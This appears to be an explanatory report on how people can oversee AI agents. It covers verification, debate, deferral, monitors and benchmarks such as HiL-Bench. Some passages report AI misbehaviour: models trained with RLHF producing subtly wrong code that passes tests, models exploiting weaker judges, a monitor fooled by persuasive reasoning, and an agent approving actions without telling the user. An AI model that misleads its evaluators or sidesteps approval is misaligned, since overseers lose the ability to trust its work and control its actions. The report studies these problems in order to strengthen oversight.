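Participants also found the display repetitive and tiring to return to after doing something else. The second study therefore tested three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A text with citations linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. For each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one, and could still open the full record.

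| Display | Wrong answers identified | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so part of the difference may be because some errors were easier to spot. In their comments, participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". An agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong line on the last page, and a flowchart of those steps is unlikely to show the mistake.

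The third study was a controlled comparison of the old display with a new one. The new display built the specification into the full record, linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked it as met, unknown or contradicted. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
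| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. The averages in the paper imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but also rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. Whether the new display saved time is uncertain because, with so few participants, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The increase in misplaced confidence is somewhat better supported, although its interval only just excludes zero.

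The ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. Displaying an unfaithful record this way makes it more convincing. A separate program that checked each requirement against the website would avoid this, provided it did not make the same mistakes as the agent.

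Participants valued the list of assumptions, and any agent's display should probably include one. Several errors in the first study involved choices the agent had made without asking, such as whether the family lived in Washington State and so paid a lower price. An ordinary list of actions doesn't show such choices because the agent took no action to make them. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. Developers of real agents would still need a way to produce such lists automatically, and an agent won't list an assumption it doesn't recognise.

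### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Experiments with simpler systems had already raised doubts about explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. They received advice, with or without an explanation, from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and machine together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The students who directed unmanned vehicles in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment responded in much the same way to a more transparent display.

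An automated monitor can have a similar weakness. Exame describes a test in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules in a simulation. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, or the two models may share blind spots, a risk AISI has pointed out for related models. Nobody has published the number of records or the reason for the difference. In other experiments, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed in the actions. An organisation could have one monitor judge the actions before a second one reads the reasoning, so that persuasive reasoning cannot stop the first from raising an alarm.

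Explanations can sometimes help, however. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, because following a marked path takes much less effort than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong advice when more money depended on the right answer.

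A rough calculation shows how this applies to an agent. Let e be the chance that the agent's result is wrong, q the share of errors that a check would reveal, and L the loss from an undetected error, measured in working time. A check that takes time v is worth making only if

e × q × L > v.

Suppose 5 percent of results are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. The check then saves time only if it takes less than 1.5 minutes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' controlled study, people took nearly four minutes to find only about half of the errors, so such a check would take more time than it saves. If a missed error would waste an eight-hour working day, the same check would be worth up to 12 minutes.

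The check also has to be quicker than redoing the task, or the supervisor might as well redo it. Many participants in the controlled study did, because they had a browser open and the questions were small enough. An explanation for the aquarium task would save effort if it listed the four prices beside links to their source pages, but not if it gave ten paragraphs on how the agent planned its search.

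Unlike most explanations, a path through the maze doesn't need to be faithful to how the machine found it, because a path that leads to the exit is right either way. The same is true of a price with a link to its source. But when the supervisor wants to predict what an agent will do next time, as with the printer's invoices, she needs to know the real cause of its behaviour, and checking the result won't reveal it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although nobody has checked that the plan is faithful.

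### Signals from inside the model

If the written reasoning cannot be trusted to contain the cause, an alternative is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property from the activations. A developer collects examples with and without the property, records the activations for each and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. Young mentions research that used probes to look for information, missing from the written reasoning, about whether an answer was correct. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning.

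A supervisor could use a well-tested probe as one more alarm. It might go off when the invoice agent's activations resemble those of a model that was deceiving someone, even if the agent's written reasoning looked innocent. She could then hold the payment and read the record more carefully. As with any alarm for a rare event, the probe would need a very low false-alarm rate to be worth her time, because otherwise most of its alarms would be false.

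She could not use a probe to find out why the agent held the printer's payment. Each probe is trained to detect one property, and probably nobody has trained one to detect old notes about printers. A probe may also have learned to recognise something that merely tends to accompany the property. For example, a probe for deception might respond to any invoice that mentions fraud, much as the wolf program responded to snow. Researchers can test for this by altering the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but the work is slow and requires specialists. An update to the model may also make the probe unreliable without anyone noticing. A company that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations, so it depends on the developer to run the probe and report the result.

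Such a company can run a cruder test itself, using the same logic as the hint experiments. If the supervisor suspects the old note, she can delete it from a copy of the agent and give the copy the same invoice, without letting it make real payments. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so she should run the test several times with the note and several times without it. If the agent holds the payment in all ten runs with the note and in one of ten without it, the note is very probably the cause, whatever the agent wrote about duplicate numbers. The test takes a few minutes, but it works only for a cause she has already thought of.

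## How far can people check machine-made work that is too long or too hard for them?

A supervisor can check a price against its source web page in a few seconds. But an AI agent may also give her a 200-page proof or a week's worth of code, which she has no time to read and might not understand if she did. She then has to check only part of it, get help from another machine, or accept it unchecked.

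### What theory rules out

No program can examine any AI agent and always report correctly whether it will ever delete a company's backups. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete the backups. To find out whether some unrelated calculation finishes, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes the backups. This program deletes them only if the calculation finishes, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

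The theorem still leaves a supervisor many options. People can prove properties of a particular program, and a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" may be useful. A company can also limit what an agent can do. If the operating system reliably denies an agent access to the backups, nobody has to analyse the agent to know that it can't delete them.

The theorem also does not prevent anyone from working out what an ordinary neural network will do in a single pass. A pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, so the difficulty is the amount of work those steps take.

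### Verifying neural networks

Many networks are built from neurons called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A typical property is that a network gives a picture the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample by running the network on it. But every known method of proving that no counterexample exists can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

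Verification programs avoid most of these combinations by calculating ranges. If a neuron's input is 2x − y + 1, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2, the input lies between 1.6 and 2.1. The neuron is always on, so the program can ignore the case where it is off. When a neuron could be in either state, the program splits the problem in two and calculates the ranges again.

These methods have improved a lot. Katz and colleagues tested theirs on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks on its 45 networks of 300 neurons each took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes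 per check.

The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

The upper figure makes the programs look more powerful than they are. The largest network classifies photographs, and some of the properties involved changing a single pixel. The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but their creators had cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. The winner settled 38 of the 60 problems in a set that deliberately included very hard ones.

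One set of problems concerned chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classified the list. The competitors needed a proof for this small network only, showing that it gave the right answer for every list in a box drawn around the lists for known paraphrases. If the language model places a new paraphrase outside the box, the proof does not cover that paraphrase.

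A supervisor of an AI agent wants to know that it will not delete a backup the company needs, but nobody knows how to express this requirement as a range of numbers.

The verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable test for a claim that none exists. They learn that such a claim is false only if somebody finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, the program in second place, was itself largely machine-made. Its team created it with Claude Code in two months. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but its claims that no counterexample exists have had a weaker test than its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to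 produce proofs that another program can check.

### When checking is easier than finding

Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but checking it takes only one multiplication. Similarly, a school can quickly confirm that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, even if the timetable took days to make. These answers are easy to check because they contain everything needed for a short, direct test.

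A supervisor usually has no quick way to check a claim that something does not exist. If an agent reports a security hole in a program and supplies the input that triggers it, she can try that input. If the agent reports that the program has no security holes, she may have to search the whole program herself.

Checking also saves little effort if it requires the same knowledge as the work. Someone who can't read Hungarian can't check a translation into Hungarian, however short it is. Some work can't be properly judged until it is too late. A plan for a new warehouse may look sensible today and prove to be a mistake five years later.

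### Checking a sample

If a piece of work is too long to check completely, the supervisor can check a random sample. Suppose it has 200 steps and she checks 20 of them. If one step is flawed, she has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If five are flawed, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(195, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 41%,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

She would have to check 90 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw if five steps were flawed, and 190 if only one was. This assumes that she recognises every flaw she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, her chances from checking 20 steps fall to 5 percent if one step is flawed and about 23 percent if five are.

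How much this matters depends on whether the steps rely on each other. If they are 200 separate invoices, one missed error means one wrong payment, and the sample still gives her a rough idea of how often the agent is wrong. In a 200-step proof, one flawed step can invalidate the conclusion, so checking a sample of 20 steps gives her almost no protection. She can improve her chances by checking the steps that look riskiest, if she can tell which those are.

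### Proof assistants

Formal proofs are the most favourable case for human checking. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the proof's length hardly matters to the supervisor. She still has to check that the formal statement being proved, and the definitions it uses, match what she meant.

Suppose a company wants to prove that its payment program never pays twice for the same order. It formalizes this as the claim that the program never pays two invoices with the same number, and Lean accepts the proof. A supplier then bills the same order again under a new invoice number and receives a second payment. The proof is correct, but the company proved the wrong statement. Mathematicians can make similar mistakes because Lean has its own conventions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

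OpenAI provided a large test of this approach in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Such proofs need not take long to produce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model had worked for 88 hours on an earlier claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

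The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

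Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that someone found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

The Lean proofs are the strongest evidence for any of the results, though mathematicians must still check that the formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. Reviewing such claims normally takes months or years. An independent advisory group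 that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings either.

Poor writing slows the review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. With a Lean proof, he could check whether the result is true, but he would still have trouble learning anything from it.

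OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Selection like this can raise the share of errors among the results that readers see. For example, if a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for only 1 percent of the other 3,600, a developer that publishes every convincing proof will publish 436 results, of which 36, or about one in twelve, are wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate such effects.

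### Code that outpaces its reviewers

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so companies depend on people to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

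The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a pull request had also risen from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
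| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the change was larger than the percentages show. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received written comments rose by about two thirds, so people were reviewing more than before but could not keep up.

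He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared had not been catching much. But counting reversals and bug fixes misses any defect that nobody has noticed yet, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He et al. also warn that code may become harder to maintain in ways their data do not show.

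This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them. Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came from a minority of very active contributors.

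People may spend more time reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. Neither result shows whether reviewers found more errors as a result of the extra effort. Reviewers may also become habituated and check the code less carefully.

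### Training that rewards convincing work

Checking is even harder if training has shaped the work to pass the check. Many language models learn from human feedback. People rate answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. The ratings depend on what looks correct to the raters, so an answer with a mistake they miss can get as high a rating as a correct one.

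*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a programming task, the trained model produced partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually look for. A reviewer who treats obvious mistakes as a sign of deeper ones therefore loses that warning.

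The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not set out to make the model mislead anyone. Their models are now old, but the incentive they studied exists wherever a developer trains on the judgements of people who can be fooled. Machine judges can be fooled too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge.

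A developer can keep some checks useful by never training on their results. For example, one group of reviewers might rate the programs used in training, while a second group tests finished programs with different methods. If the second group finds many more errors than the first, the first group's ratings have probably become a poor guide to quality.

### Critics

A supervisor can also use a second system, a critic, to look for errors. The critic helps most when it identifies a specific flaw that she can check herself. In the example of 200 steps with one flaw, suppose the critic lists five suspicious steps, and the list includes the flawed step 80 percent of the time. If she checks those five and can recognise the flaw, she has an 80 percent chance of finding it, compared with 2.5 percent if she checks five steps chosen at random.

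A critic's general verdict is less useful than a specific objection. When the mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the OpenAI manuscripts, the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This may be right, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't judge the accusation any better than the proof. If the model had pointed to a sign error in a particular line, that reader might have been able to check it.

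The critic's failure to object is also weak evidence that the work is correct if the critic tends to miss the same errors as the first system. If it raises many mistaken objections, the supervisor has to spend time refuting them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments on pull requests.

### Debate

In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Each system is rewarded for winning, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

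Checkers illustrates why debate between two systems might work. Suppose the systems disagree about whether White can force a win from a certain position. The judge could never examine every possible continuation, but if the systems play the position out against each other, and both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who wins. Debaters similarly narrow the whole question to the one step on which they disagree.

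A judge who can only carry out short checks can verify the answer to any problem in the class NP if somebody supplies a suitable proof. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time, such as working out who wins certain board games on very large boards.

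The theorem assumes that both debaters find the best possible arguments and that the judge makes no mistake in the final short check. In practice, a dishonest debater may present a long argument with a flaw that its opponent cannot find, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in later formal work on debate, the verifier is an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. When a person is the verifier, any guarantee also depends on how often she gets a check wrong.

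Experiments on debate with real judges have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in earlier studies where the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting judges answer the question directly.

In their own experiments, with 507 human participants, the researchers gave the debaters no hidden text. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Judges had to decide, for instance, whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Some judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others, instead of reading a debate, questioned a single adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for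 either the true or the false answer.

| What the judges used | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, in groups that later held a discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |
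| Debate, with group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The main result, the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, is weaker than it looks. The judges chose between two answers, so a group that started at 41.3 percent would tend to rise toward 50 percent even if everyone guessed again. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The lead of about 9 percentage points over the single adviser could also be chance with groups of this size.

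The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and most real advisers are right more often than that. The test is more relevant to a supervisor who fears that a system may be deceiving her. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers who argued this way, and were therefore less accurate.

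Votes weighted by confidence produced the highest accuracy, but this result came from a reanalysis of judgements already collected. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. The judges' confidence was more useful. Among those who had read debates, 61.3 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A supervisor could act on confident judgements and send the others for closer examination, but in this experiment that would have meant sending almost three quarters of all judgements.

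Reading debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that wants to replace human judges with a cheaper model would therefore have to test that model first.

It would also have to repeat the test when the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger.

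## When should the machine call for a human?

People can check only part of what a machine does, so it helps if the machine itself picks out the decisions that need a person. A call is worth making if

e × L × d > c,

where e and L are again the chance of an error and the loss from it, d is the chance that the person corrects the error, and c is the cost of interrupting her.

Suppose an AI agent is about to pay an invoice. The payment has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong payment loses $500, and interrupting a supervisor costs $2. A supervisor who corrects 80 percent of errors saves $8 per call on average, so she is worth calling. If she corrects only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment, a call saves $1.36 on average, which is less than the interruption costs. With these figures, she has to correct at least 20 percent of errors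 to justify the interruption.

Even if a call is not worth making, the agent should not necessarily go ahead. Without a call, the payment has an expected loss of $10. With the attentive supervisor, the expected cost is $4, of which $2 comes from errors she misses and $2 is for her time. If the payment brings in $6, it is therefore worth making only if she checks it. If only the inattentive supervisor is available, the agent should drop the payment or find a version it can undo.

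The rule leaves out the correct actions that a supervisor wrongly stops. It also treats d as fixed, although a supervisor who gets needless calls learns to approve without looking, which lowers d. Both are reasons to call somewhat less often than the rule suggests. The hardest number to obtain is e, because a language model's confidence in its own answer is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

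### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can use a model's confidence even when that confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. One robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one were on the counter.

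The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps only the options that meet a threshold. The researchers set this threshold beforehand, using 400 example situations in which they had marked the correct option.

Suppose they want the correct option to be kept in 85 percent of new situations. They rank the 400 examples from highest to lowest by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and use the 341st value as the threshold. If a new situation is of the same kind as the examples, its correct option is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of reaching the threshold is 341/401, or just over 85 percent. Ren and colleagues made their thresholds slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

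If the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both options are above it and the robot asks the person to choose. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl and the model had given it 0.93, only that option would be above the threshold and the robot would act.

If errors were independent, a task with five steps, each right 85 percent of the time, would be right at every step only 44 percent of the time. To make the guarantee cover the whole task, Ren and colleagues scored each example task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step.

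In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 percent, the robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87 percent of trials and asked for help in 67 percent. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, it asked for help in 81 percent of trials to achieve the same success rate. Without help, its plans were correct 62 percent of the time. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10 to 24 percent compared with other methods. With GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were less useful, the robot still met its target but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

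These are high rates of asking, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The threshold limits how often the robot is wrong, not how much damage it does. The permitted 15 percent of failures could include every task involving a metal bowl, so someone who cares about L would want a stricter target for dangerous steps.

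### Deferring where people do better

A machine can also be unsure about a case that its supervisor would find just as hard, and then calling her achieves little. Learning to defer addresses this by training the system on human decisions as well as on correct answers. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a method with two learned parts, a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that decides which cases to pass to the expert. In its simplest form, training tries to minimise

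machine errors on the cases it keeps + human errors on the cases it passes on.

A developer can add the cost of an interruption for each case the machine passes on.

For example, suppose a company has 800 domestic invoices and 200 in foreign currencies. The agent gets 1 percent of the domestic invoices and 20 percent of the foreign ones wrong, which makes 48 errors. An accountant would get 3 percent of the domestic invoices and 5 percent of the foreign ones wrong, which makes 34. If the agent handles the domestic invoices and passes the foreign ones to the accountant, the total falls to 18.

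Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the classifier should also learn to make up for the expert's weaknesses, instead of aiming for the lowest average error. A classifier that specialised in domestic invoices might get only 0.5 percent of them wrong but 40 percent of the foreign ones. It would make 84 errors on its own, far more than before, but only 14 together with the accountant, so a company that chose its software by average accuracy would pick the wrong classifier for this team.

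The method needs records of what the expert decided, which are expensive to collect, so Charusaie and colleagues also designed ways to learn from fewer of them. It also relies on the expert's performance staying the same. If the accountant leaves, or has to handle twice as many invoices, the agent may keep sending foreign invoices to a person even when it would handle them at least as well itself.

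### Errors the machine is sure about

Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the ones used to set the rule. Suppose the office buys metal bowls with a coating that looks like plastic. The model gives the wrong bowl a probability of 0.95, so only one option remains and the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking. The 85 percent guarantee no longer applies, but the robot's behaviour doesn't show this. Setting a new threshold is fairly quick, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 examples in 1.5 to 4 hours, but somebody first has to realise that the old one is out of date.

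The machine is sometimes also confident but wrong in familiar situations. No rule based on its confidence will catch these errors, so safeguards against them have to work independently of that confidence.

As a safeguard, a separate program can compare each new case with past ones and call a person when it finds an unusual one, such as an invoice ten times larger than any the supplier has sent before. This works only if the program measures whatever makes the case unusual. It would probably not flag the coated bowls, because they look like bowls the robot has seen many times.

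A fixed limit can trigger a review even when the machine detects nothing unusual. A company might require approval for every payment over $10,000, however high the agent's confidence that the payment is correct. In *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), software outside the agent enforces such limits. It intercepts the agent's action, pauses the work, shows a person the proposed action with its context, and continues according to that person's decision. The agent may also request a review, but it can't skip a mandatory one as long as all its actions pass through this software. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 150 times with a script that approved every request. These runs can show that the pauses happen, but not whether a person would have decided well.

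Commercial products do not always enforce their limits so strictly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", a language model sometimes appeared to approve actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A draft is harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked every time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. Both products may have changed since.

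Some machines cannot wait for a human to respond. The Simplex architecture allows such a machine to switch to a simpler controller instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, although nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller performs simple operations, such as stopping. A monitor selects which controller runs the system.

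The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose a rover drives at a steady 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres ahead. This calculation does not depend on how the neural network steers or how confident it is.

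Safety now depends on the safe controller and the monitor, so both have to be reliable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. Engineers can verify the controller and monitor thoroughly in advance, or the system can keep calculating a safe path while it runs and fall back on the latest one when necessary.

Control must also return to the better controller eventually, or a single false alarm could leave the rover in its slow mode permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write that the traditional design leaves the safe controller in charge forever. Their version retrains the neural network after it proposes an unsafe action and can later hand control back to it. They applied it to a rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows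 control to return once the system is safe and stable.

Simplex suits vehicles better than AI agents, because an engineer can calculate a stopping distance but has no similar formula for predicting whether an email will cause harm. For an agent on a company's server, the nearest equivalent to Simplex is to withdraw the agent's permission to change anything and then call a person. This is a good default unless the agent is halfway through a change that is dangerous to leave unfinished.

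### Do AI agents ask at the right moments?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on 300 programming and database tasks. People had removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task, and many of these gaps became visible only after an agent started work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of the gaps. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

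| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions aimed at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

None of the four models solved more than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The two GPT models rarely asked and mostly went ahead on their own assumptions.

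The success rates are low partly because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. An agent that asks about 61 percent of gaps will ask about all four in a task only about 14 percent of the time, if its misses are independent. With three attempts, it would succeed on about 36 percent of tasks, which is close to Claude's result. In ordinary work, some wrong guesses would matter less.

Agents have since improved quickly. An earlier version of the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with about 28 percent of all tasks solved. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent. Trinh and colleagues had already shown that reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask better questions. But two thirds of the tasks are public, so some developers may have trained on similar ones.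 The share of tasks solved also does not account for needless questions, which Trinh and colleagues measure separately with a score that combines the last two columns of the table. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 percent.

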